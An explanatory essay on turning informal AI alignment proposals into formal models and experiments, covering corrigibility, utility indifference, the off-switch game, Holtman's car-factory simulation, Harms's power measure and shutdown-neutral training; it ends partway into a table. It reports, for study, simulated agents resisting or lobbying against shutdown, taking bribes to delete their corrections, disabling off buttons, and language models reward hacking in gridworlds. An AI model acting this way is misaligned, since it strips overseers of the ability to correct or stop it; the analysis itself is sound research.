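# What happens when informal AI alignment proposals are turned into working systems

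## What is an alignment proposal, and what counts as implementing it?

AI alignment is the attempt to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend. Much of the field's thinking took the form of alignment proposals, which describe, mostly in words, how to build or train an AI to do this. Some include mathematics, but few of the early ones came with a runnable program. Implementing a proposal means turning it into something that people can run or at least calculate: a formal model, a simulation, an experiment with people or a trained system. Implementers have to make decisions that the text left open, and the results sometimes depend on those decisions.

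### Why the early work was prose

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concerned smarter-than-human systems, which did not exist. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that without working designs for such systems, most alignment work was "difficult if not impossible" to begin. They wanted to know exactly what problem a safe system has to solve and why a given practical system would solve it. The second question has to wait until there is a practical system, but theorists could start on the first at once. They took chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves, and although no computer can search the whole tree, his description gave chess programming its basic concepts.

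Some early alignment texts did not aim to describe a system that could be built. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden (2023) discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agree. Yudkowsky did not specify how much agreement is enough, but Burden considers the idea more a design philosophy than a blueprint, so it would be unfair to fault it for missing such details. Burden says work before 2014 was largely theoretical. Experiments became common once deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, gave researchers some idea of what advanced AI might look like.

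### Four proposals

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues listed what such an AI would have to do and reported that they knew of no design that did all of it.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, which repeats two steps. In amplification, a person answers hard questions by giving parts of them to copies of an AI assistant. In distillation, a model is trained to reproduce this team's answers more quickly, and the improved model becomes the assistant for the next round.

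*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. The scheme rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a contest.

Constitutional training starts from a constitution, a short written list of principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model revise its own answers to follow these principles, then use the same principles to compare pairs of answers. These comparisons replaced human ratings of harmfulness.

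Amplification, debate and constitutional training all change the overseer, meaning the person or system whose judgment supplies the training signal.

### What a typical proposal states and omits

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compares the proposals by asking four questions about each. Would people like a model that pursued the training objective (outer alignment)? Would training produce such a model (inner alignment)? Could a team with a reasonable lead train it without losing that lead? Would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI to do?

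Six of the eleven proposals are forms of amplification, and a seventh is debate. Another uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. The training environment in this proposal is meant to reward cooperation and honesty. Another learns a reward from human feedback for a single narrow task. "STEM AI" trains only on science, engineering and mathematics. In "microscope AI", the model never acts, and people study its internals to find out what it has learned about the data.

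The entries are fairly specific about who trains what on which signal. In Hubinger's entry on debate, for example, a model argues against a copy of itself, each side can cross-examine earlier versions of the other, and both get transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to look for deception. But the entries leave out most of the details a programmer would need to implement the proposals.

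| Proposal | What the text asks for | What the builder still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | An environment that rewards corrigibility, honesty and cooperation | Which environment does that |
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | A model that imitates a person who consults the model, with regular checks for deception | Which people, how often to check, what counts as "transparent enough" |
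| Microscope AI | A halt if the model turns out to be optimizing and not merely predicting | How to tell the two apart, if anyone can |
| Narrow reward modeling | An agent that halts in a "sufficiently out-of-distribution" state, one unlike its training | How unlike |
| Debate with transparency tools | Two models arguing before a human judge | Which questions, which judges, how long a debate |

Hubinger acknowledges these gaps. He writes that whether honesty wins a debate depends heavily on the questions, the judges and the length of the debate, but he leaves all three open. This is reasonable in a comparison that isn't meant as a manual. He also warns that each entry is "a particular version" of its scheme and that the inventors might describe it differently.

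A late entry in the list trains a model both to imitate a person who consults the model and to help that person earn reward in some environment. The proposal leaves the builder to decide how the balance between these goals shifts during training, which is more than a detail. If it shifts towards imitation, then in the theoretical limit the model behaves like a huge tree of people consulting one another. If it shifts towards reward, the limit is whatever behavior earns the most reward in the environment. Hubinger expects imitation to be safer in most cases, but the proposal as described covers both.

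*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses a later template, which separates a training goal (the model that developers want) from a training rationale (how they mean to get it). The template makes proposals easier to compare, but it does not supply thresholds, so a proposal can include both parts without specifying when the agent should halt.

### Four stages of implementation

A formal model is the simplest kind of implementation. It usually needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that an agent can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Soares and colleagues reduced shutdown to three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a button or don't, and the agent acts again. They then had to choose how much utility the agent gets from a shutdown, a quantity their verbal definition of corrigibility doesn't mention.

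The toy simulation, a small program in a world with few rules, comes next. Leike, Martic and colleagues built a set of these at DeepMind for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). An agent moves around a grid and collects a reward it can see, while a performance function hidden from it scores what the designers wanted. In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box straight down earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden score, while a detour that pushes it sideways earns 43 on both. An agent that maximizes visible reward therefore pushes the box down, which earns it two more points than the detour but lowers the hidden score by eight.

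*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) put language models in these worlds. Language models, which chatbots run on, are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. One world is a boat race with arrow tiles that give reward. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, stepped on and off a single arrow tile and never got around the track. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in the measure instead of doing the task. A good score can also be misleading. In a world that tests whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible hidden score, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

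Some proposals depend on people in ways that a grid environment cannot reproduce. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) therefore recommends experiments in which people play both the AI systems and the judge. Machine learning at the time could not sustain a serious argument in ordinary language, and the paper predicts that problems on the human side would appear only in realistic discussion. For instance, it suggests that debate may amplify judges' strengths and weaknesses, helping those above some level of ability and making weaker ones worse. These experiments are limited because a person hired to argue one side has not gone through the training that would push an AI to win by any available means.

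The last stage is a trained language model. Bai and colleagues reached it in a single paper, which presented both the method and the working assistant. Work on corrigibility has moved much more slowly, and Nayebi (2026) still uses the 2015 list of requirements as the starting definition.

Before that last stage, the implementer nearly always replaces something hard with something easier. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers already had a correct description of safe shutdown, and called the assumption unrealistic. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a hand-coded algorithm, and said their experiments did not show whether people can split up real tasks. Irving and colleagues had their debaters reveal pixels of a handwritten digit because dialogue systems were too weak. Each of these counts as an implementation of only part of a proposal, and the part left out is often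 the one people doubt.

Readers also need a baseline, the score to beat, to interpret the results. In the pixel experiment, the judge was a small program that saw six pixels. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time at baseline and 88.9% of the time with debate. An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one component to see how much it mattered. Bai and colleagues ran one by having the model revise its answer without criticizing it first, which gave less harmless answers.

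### Degrees of freedom, and which of them matter

A degree of freedom is a choice the implementer must make because the proposal's text does not settle it. Implementation is useful for finding these choices, but it can also expose two other things, and it helps to distinguish the three.

An open choice is a point where the text allows several options and the programmer knows she is picking one. An unstated assumption is a condition that the scheme needs but the text never mentions, and usually nobody notices it until it fails. A contradiction occurs when two requirements cannot both hold, and an outright failure occurs when a faithful version does not do what the text promised. More detail in the text would settle an open choice, but it would not fix a scheme whose requirements conflict.

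Psychologists had the same problem with theories of the mind. *A Linguistic–Sensorimotor Model of the Basic‐Level Advantage in Category Verification* warns that theories stated only in words may contain hidden assumptions or contradict themselves. *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science* argues that building a model forces researchers to spell out intuitions they would otherwise never examine.

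Most choices that a text leaves open are harmless, such as which programming language a debate runs in. A choice matters if two versions equally faithful to the text give results that differ by more than the variation between runs, and by enough to change a reader's conclusion about whether the scheme works. A text is underdetermined if it leaves such a choice open.

*Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* describes a case that clearly meets the test. Chess experts who hear a position dictated piece by piece can reconstruct more than 80% of it if it comes from a real game, but at most 60% if the pieces are placed at random. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch had a verbal theory of memory that seemed to explain this. When Fernand Gobet programmed the theory, recall ranged from 10% to 100% for both kinds of position, depending on the settings, so the verbal theory could also have explained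 the opposite result.

AI experiments seldom offer such a clean comparison, since a team often builds one version and reports on it. The boat race comes close. The agents of 2017 could not read instructions, so Leike and colleagues did not have to decide whether to tell an agent its goal, but researchers testing language models do. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.06 on the hidden measure when Çağatan and Zhao did not tell it the goal, and 21.96 when they told it to complete laps. By the test above, that choice matters a good deal. It does not explain the whole failure, though, because the "thinking" version of the same model scored 48.42, around the maximum, without being told the goal.

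### "Ask a human when unsure"

Suppose a hospital pharmacy installs a program that approves routine prescriptions, and its entire safety policy is "ask a human when unsure". Implementing even this short policy requires many choices.

The programmer must decide how unsure the program has to be before it asks a human. She needs a measure of confidence, which could be the probability that the model gives its own answer or how often it changes its mind over five attempts. These two measures will flag different prescriptions. She also needs a threshold, which depends on the harm of a mistake, *L*, and the harm of interrupting someone, *c*. The policy mentions neither. If *p* is the program's chance of being right and the human is never wrong, asking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, that is, when *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*. The program should therefore ask whenever it is less than 90% sure if a mistake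 is ten times as bad as an interruption, and whenever it is less than 99.9% sure if a mistake is a thousand times as bad.

"The human" could mean the doctor who wrote the prescription, the pharmacist on duty or the company that sold the program. People make mistakes, and if the human is right with probability *q*, the rule for asking becomes *p* < *q* − *c*/*L*. If the human is right 95% of the time, a program that is 96% sure should never ask, however serious the possible error. Few people who wrote such a policy would expect that, because they would have assumed that the human knows better.

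Developers who use reinforcement learning to train a program to ask staff for approval must decide how much reward to deduct for each request. If the deduction is large, the program will learn to stop asking. If there is no deduction, it may ask about everything, until the staff approve its requests without reading them.

Developers must also decide what the program should do while it waits. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that inaction is usually a safe fallback, but acknowledges that a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. Holding back a vitamin order overnight does no harm, but holding back an antidote might kill someone. If the hospital adds a second rule, "never delay an emergency prescription", no program can obey both rules when an emergency prescription arrives at three in the morning and nobody is on duty.

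The policy fails the test even without the second rule. If two programs each estimate a 95% chance that the same prescription is fine, the one with a 90% threshold approves it on its own and the one with a 99.9% threshold sends it to the pharmacist, yet both comply with the policy.

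## What did writing corrigibility as mathematics reveal?

Soares and colleagues first listed the requirements for a corrigible AI in ordinary language. It should tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

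To get something they could calculate, they narrowed the list to an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job as well as it can.

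This translation already left out the requirements to report a broken safety measure and to avoid deception unrelated to the button.

One obvious method is to penalize the agent for lying or for blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues rejected it because an agent with a reason to deceive people would then look for ways to deceive them that the written definition of deception doesn't cover. They did not want to build a machine that runs such a search, even if they expected the search to fail.

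### Utility indifference

The construction they tried instead goes back to *Utility indifference*, in which Armstrong (2010) imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This threat only gives a clever AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, rather than to behave. Armstrong's remedy was to make the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

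An agent is indifferent to being shut down only if it expects the same utility from shutting down as from continuing to operate. If it expects 10 units from normal operation and 3 from shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 20, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A value of 10 removes both incentives until the agent's expectations change. If it then wins the lottery, for example, it expects more than 10 from continuing and again has a reason to prevent shutdown.

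Soares and colleagues therefore added a correction that keeps up with the agent's prospects. Write *N* for the utility of the normal job, *S* for the utility of shutting down properly, *a* for the agent's first action and E for an expected value. The agent maximizes *U*, where

*U* = *N*, if nobody presses the button

*U* = *S* + *f*(*a*), if somebody does

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

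The first term of *f* adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't sacrifice any utility just to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down after a press, because *f* depends only on its first action and cannot affect its choice of final action.

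But the agent also won't give up any utility to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that leaving out the stop function saves effort worth 0.01 but makes an eventual shutdown 1,000 units worse. If somebody presses the button, the agent loses the 1,000, but *f* also deducts 1,000 less, so the agent is still 0.01 ahead. It therefore leaves the stop function out, no matter how small the saving or how bad the shutdown.

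They found another failure in an example with a coin toss. The agent gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from watching the toss is 5. But the agent could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent that same 10 when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm. By the same logic, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads. In a more complex environment, an agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointing outcome, so that people would press the button.

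Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the building site, where the requirements conflict. An agent that does its normal job as well as it can until someone presses the button will not put any resources into staying stoppable, but another requirement says it must. The word "otherwise" in the last requirement obscured the question of how much the agent should put in. Telling the agent to put staying stoppable above everything else would not solve this, since it might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

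The assumption that programmers can already describe a safe shutdown also hides choices. An agent partway through constructing a building could drop all its machines at once and endanger people nearby, or it could dismantle what it had built and stay partly active for days.

### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) returned to the same five requirements with a different method. Holtman developed a simulator, a mathematical model of the agent and a set of proofs in parallel, using the results of each to guide the others. The simulated agent does not learn. It predicts its small world perfectly because it can run a copy of the simulator's physics.

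The agent manages a car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car earns it 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses it 2 points afterwards. Each electric car always earns it 1 point. By default, people press the button at the end of step six, but the agent can build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

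Without any correction, the agent obeyed the button but lobbied to have it pressed later. When each round of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, the button was never pressed during the factory's lifetime. In one version of this world, raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying, but raising it to 2.5 made the agent lobby for an earlier press, so someone would have to know the right figure before switching the agent on.

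Holtman's correction makes the agent calculate the figure when the button is pressed. The agent adds the value of continuing under the old rewards and subtracts the value of continuing under the new ones. This is utility indifference again. Unlike the 2015 model, Holtman's also treats the agent's reward function as part of the world that the agent or anyone else might alter. In the simulations, the corrected agent stopped lobbying. It built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, no matter how effective lobbying would have been.

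Holtman then added more things to the world, and the agent began to misbehave again. In one run, something was going to disable the electric production line at step ten, and the agent could have prevented this early on by making one fewer car. It didn't, because until the button was pressed it acted roughly as if nobody would ever press it, and the factory later stood idle. In another run, the agent stopped production to upgrade the petrol line just before the button was pressed, and never used the upgrade.

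To protect the electric line, Holtman added a 10,000-point penalty for letting the value of obeying the button fall below a minimum. This amounted to a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain the sensors and actuators (the devices it acts through) it will need after a press. The upgrade remained, and Holtman describes such investments as a side effect of making the agent corrigible.

When the factory manager could build a second petrol line run by an assistant, the new penalty also made it choose an assistant that could receive a stop signal. The penalty did not have this effect when the assistant made only petrol engines, because the rewards counted only finished cars. Holtman discussed several remedies but in the end assumed that an advanced agent would usually want to keep control of its assistants anyway. His solution to the requirement that Soares and colleagues could not meet therefore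 depends partly on this assumption.

Another weakness appeared when a visitor called the Bribal Cat offered the agent extra petrol cars to delete its own correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then went back to lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function raised the required bribe to 5,006 cars. Holtman warns against making the penalty larger, because the agent might then devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to tamper with it.

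A small incentive can also be enough to make an indifferent agent disable the button. The agent left the button alone when disabling it reduced production by 1%, but was willing to disable it when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman proposes building the button so that tampering always uses substantial resources. This is sensible engineering, but it depends on the designers thinking of every way in which tampering might benefit the agent.

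The proof also requires that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact, that the rewards don't depend on which version of the agent collects them, and that the rest of the world doesn't react to which reward function is in the agent's computer. A more complicated design in the same paper doesn't need the last condition.

Critics objected that the theorem covers only a narrow sense of "corrigible". It applies to an agent that already has a correct model of its world, in which the designers can identify the event "someone pressed the button". A learning system has to work out from a signal whether a person pressed the button or a rock fell on it. Holtman replied that mathematical papers normally prove things within stated limits, and that the definition came from the 2015 list. That is a fair defense of the proof, but Holtman also reports finding, in later work,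 an agent that provably meets every requirement on the list and is still less corrigible than people would want, so the list doesn't capture the whole idea.

### The off-switch game

The agents described so far know exactly what they are supposed to maximize. Another approach is to make the agent unsure what people want, so that it has something to learn from them. Soares and colleagues considered this in 2015 and were unconvinced. They gave the example of an agent that maximizes people's inner satisfaction without knowing what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

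*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the idea as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but does not know whether it is good for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who does know, either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human.

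Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone and deferring instead of acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

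Now let the human choose wrongly at a rate *e*. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot, like the hospital pharmacy's program, defers only to someone who errs less often than it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

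As in the pharmacy, a penalty for asking lowers the threshold. With a penalty of 1, the robot asks only if the human errs less than 30% of the time. With a penalty above 4, it would not ask even a perfect human. People might want this from a household robot, since one that asked permission to pick up each plate would be tiresome. The word "corrigible" is too imprecise to determine whether it still applies to such a robot.

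The robot's incentive to defer also depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalized the calculation to allow different error rates for good and bad actions. In the example above, a careless human who approves everything leaves the robot with an expected payoff of 2, the same as it would get by acting alone. An overcautious human who blocks every bad action and 70% of the good ones leaves it with only 1.8. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass the overcautious human but not the careless one, which is the reverse of what most safety engineers would want.

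Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the human allows an action worth *u* is 1/(1 + exp(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 10, the human allows an action worth −10 about 27% of the time, but allows one worth −50 less than 1% of the time. Under a constant error rate, the human would allow a disastrous action as often as a slightly harmful one. "The human sometimes makes mistakes" fits both models, but a robot might defer to the human under one and not the other.

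The game also ends after one move, so the robot gives up no future rewards by switching off. Suppose instead that the game lasts 100 rounds, that the robot has a second action with the same odds, and that the robot can choose whether to obey. It proposes the first action, and a perfectly reliable human tells it to switch off. If the human can answer only "go ahead" or "switch off", the robot learns that the first action is bad but nothing about the second. By staying on, it can propose the second action in the next round and, if that action is good, repeat it for all 99 remaining rounds. Staying on has an expected value of 0.6 × 99 × 10 = 594, against 0 for obeying. Letting the human answer "wait" removes this reason to disobey, because "switch off" then means that the second action is bad too. The incentive to obey therefore depends on the number of rounds and the answers the human can give,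 neither of which is part of the idea that an AI should be unsure what people want.

### A sign error in the reward

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain in a very orderly way. It does not know one quantity, but it does know how that quantity relates to what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, removed that guarantee. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the game, in which a robot learns a human's goals by interacting with the human.)

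In Carey's example, the robot can play safe for 1 point or take a gamble worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The two cases are equally likely, and only the human knows which one holds. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have put a plus sign where a minus sign should be, which makes the robot value the bad gamble at 54 points instead of −50. The faulty robot can learn from the human which case holds, but it gambles either way, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The error coincides with the bad case one time in twenty, which alone lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The other outcomes are worth at most 2 points each, too little to make up for this, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give.

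Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. Hard-coding obedience to the command helps, because the human can then ask for the safe option and shut the robot down if it gambles anyway, which yields 0.9 points on average. But if a route to the gamble avoids the place where the human can give the command, the faulty robot takes it.

Carey then tried two repairs to the reward function. A large reward for shutting down makes even a healthy robot shut down, which makes it useless. A simple form of utility indifference gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have received by carrying on. This works if the detour yields slightly less reward than the direct route, but fails if it yields slightly more. Holtman's factory manager later showed the same sensitivity when disabling the button raised or lowered production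 by 1%.

People want an off switch for cases in which something else has gone wrong, including a programming mistake, and Carey's robot stops obeying in exactly those cases. For uncertainty alone to make a robot safe, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, including its programmers' mistakes. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small module that people can check, although the failed repairs show that nobody had yet found a satisfactory one.

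Carey's example does not refute the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, because it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. But "uncertain about what people want" describes both robots, and distinguishing them requires specifying exactly what each is uncertain about.

### Harms's measure of power

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks the shutdown button was the wrong place to start. In the Doom Debates podcast episode *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he compares a corrigible AI to a good personal assistant, who brings decisions back to the boss along with any facts the boss may have missed. On this view, accepting shutdown is only one consequence of corrigibility, and an AI could accept shutdown and still manipulate people.

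In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target". Any other goal would give the AI reasons to resist correction, and Harms doubts that designers could balance such a goal against corrigibility. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) developed the verbal idea into a research agenda for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

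Harms also tried to write the idea as a formula. He wrote in *0. CAST* that his intuitive notion could be "straightforwardly leveraged" into a mathematical measure, although he added that the measure almost certainly missed part of what he meant. The measure starts from power. Roughly, a person has power if the world goes better by her values when she acts on those values than when she acts on someone else's:

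power = E[*v*(outcome when she acts on *v*)] − E[*v*(outcome when she acts on *v*′)]

Here *v* is one set of values and *v*′ is another drawn at random. In both terms, the world responds as if *v*′ were her real values, and only her action differs.

Harms's example is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and otherwise bring one of the other dishes at random. Her dinner is worth 44.5 to her on average. If her orders were based on random tastes instead, it would be worth 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. Perfectly obedient servants raise it to about 57. Servants who ignore her orders, read her face and always bring pizza reduce it to zero, even though her dinner is now worth 80. Harms intended this result, because a corrigible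 AI has to respond to what people tell it and not only to what it thinks they would like.

Harms scored corrigibility by taking how much an AI increases people's power, compared with doing nothing, and multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the AI changes people's values. He knew this second factor was crude. It would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy, since that might change somebody's mind.

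In 2025 Harms reported a much worse problem, which comes from the minus sign in the definition of power. Suppose an AI controls the outcome completely and can tell whether a person's action matches her values. The action almost never matches in the first term of the formula, because it comes from *v* while the world responds to *v*′, but it always matches in the second term. The AI can therefore raise the score by obeying people whose actions don't match their values and making the world terrible for people whose actions do.

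Suppose people value their own favorite outcomes at 80 on average and other people's favorites at 0, and nearly everyone values one particular outcome at −100. An AI that always obeys scores 80 − 0 = 80. An AI that obeys only when people's actions don't match their values, and otherwise brings about the hated outcome, scores 80 − (−100) = 180. In real life, people's actions usually match their values, so this AI would usually bring about the hated outcome.

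Harms found the mistake while working through a toy problem at another researcher's request. As far as he could tell, no reader of the essays had noticed it. Deleting the second term removes the reward for disaster, but then an AI that receives an ambiguous order might follow whatever values are most common. If most values favor an AI that gathers power, it would gather power until somebody clarified the order. Harms advised people not to use the formula except as a warning.

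He kept the verbal concept. Even before he found the error, he had argued against putting such formulas at the center of training, because a precise measure can keep people from noticing a better concept nearby. Nobody could compute this one exactly for a large system, so developers would have to train on an approximation. He trusts people to recognize subtly incorrigible behavior in a concrete case more than he trusts an equation to exclude it. He would therefore train an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behavior. That approach involves its own choices, as does training agents directly to accept shutdown.

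Some critics doubt that examples avoid the difficulty. Corrigibility depends heavily on not manipulating people, and nobody, including Harms, has defined manipulation precisely. A collection of examples could mix incompatible ideas of it, and which one the AI learned would be a matter of luck. Harms replied that he would start with undisputed cases in a narrow set of familiar tasks and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. This sounds workable for the familiar tasks, but somebody still has to decide what counts as manipulation each time they add new ones. Others defend the search for a formula, arguing that developers who know exactly what they are aiming for can choose better examples and tests.

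Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, accepts corrigibility as a target. In the Doom Debates episode, he objects to the plan of approaching it by finding and patching errors one at a time in a partly corrigible AI. Harms has since conceded much of this objection. He now thinks that a nearly corrigible system might need an entirely different design to become fully corrigible, and that without a better theory of how such systems think, developers would soon stop seeing errors while many remained.

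## What had to be decided to train agents that accept shutdown?

Harms would train an AI on examples because he doubts that any formula can capture corrigibility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead looks for a condition simple enough for developers to reward accurately. This condition covers only shutdown, not the rest of the 2015 list. Researchers have since turned it into a reward function and used that to train language models, so we can examine the choices they made.

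### Preferences between lives of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything an agent does from its start until its shutdown. An agent that likes paperclips would prefer a three-hour trajectory with ten paperclips to one with nine, but would have no preference between either of these and a four-hour trajectory with a thousand. "Preference" here refers only to behavior, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

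Earlier theorems about shutdown, including one by Soares and colleagues, assume that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning roughly that improving one of two tied options always breaks the tie. Utility indifference restores the tie each time it breaks, while Thornley drops the assumption. People's preferences can be incomplete too. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No assignment of utilities to the three flavors can reproduce these choices.

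Thornley addresses the worry that an agent that picks lengths at random will also decide at random whether to resist shutdown. He points out that in the real world no action guarantees a particular length, and actions only change the probabilities. He also assumes that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. The agent has no preference between lengths, so it never gives anything up to make a longer life more likely.

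Suppose the paperclip agent can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of lasting another step and finishing with 3. If it resists, it loses a paperclip at the start but has only a 10% chance of stopping early, with none, and a 90% chance of finishing with 2. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximizer resists. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. It allows shutdown because that gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in the short run and 3 instead of 2 in the long one.

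The argument holds only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, but discusses exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. Or it might take its successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect 10 paperclips in the long life instead of 2. In that case neither option is better in both the short life and the long one, and the rule doesn't determine what the agent does.

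### Turning the condition into a reward

If an agent can see everything relevant about its situation, some policy without randomness is always among the best, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent no reason to choose randomly. To get random choices, developers have to hide something from the agent.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, had an agent play the same small gridworld many times without remembering its earlier runs. Their reward function, DReST (short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories"), pays less for a length that the agent has already chosen often. For a coin worth *c*, the agent receives

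reward = λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *i* is the number of the current run, *n* is how many earlier runs in the group had the same length, *k* is how many lengths are available, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected at the length it chose. The discount λ is between 0 and 1.

With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that chose the short run first gets about 0.95 times the normal reward if it chooses short again, and 1.05 times if it switches to long. If it chose short every time, its reward in the 32nd run would be 20% of normal. The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't remember its last choice, so it has to choose at random. Dividing by *m* lets the best coin in a short run earn the same reward as a more valuable coin in a long one.

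The same paper defined two scores. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths, a standard measure of randomness:

Neutrality = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each length. A 50/50 choice between two lengths scores 1 bit, a 90/10 choice scores about 0.47, and an agent that always chooses the same length scores 0. By Thornley's definition, the 90/10 agent lacks a preference just as much as the 50/50 agent does, and so does a 99.9/0.1 agent, which scores only 0.01. The verbal condition doesn't specify how random is random enough.

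In one gridworld, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent gets a perfect score for neutrality if it presses the button half the time, and for usefulness if it always collects the best coin within reach. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes the DReST reward gets perfect scores on both. Their simple agents learned to be useful and neutral with few extra runs.

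| Choice | What the theory requires | What the experiments used |
|---|---|---|
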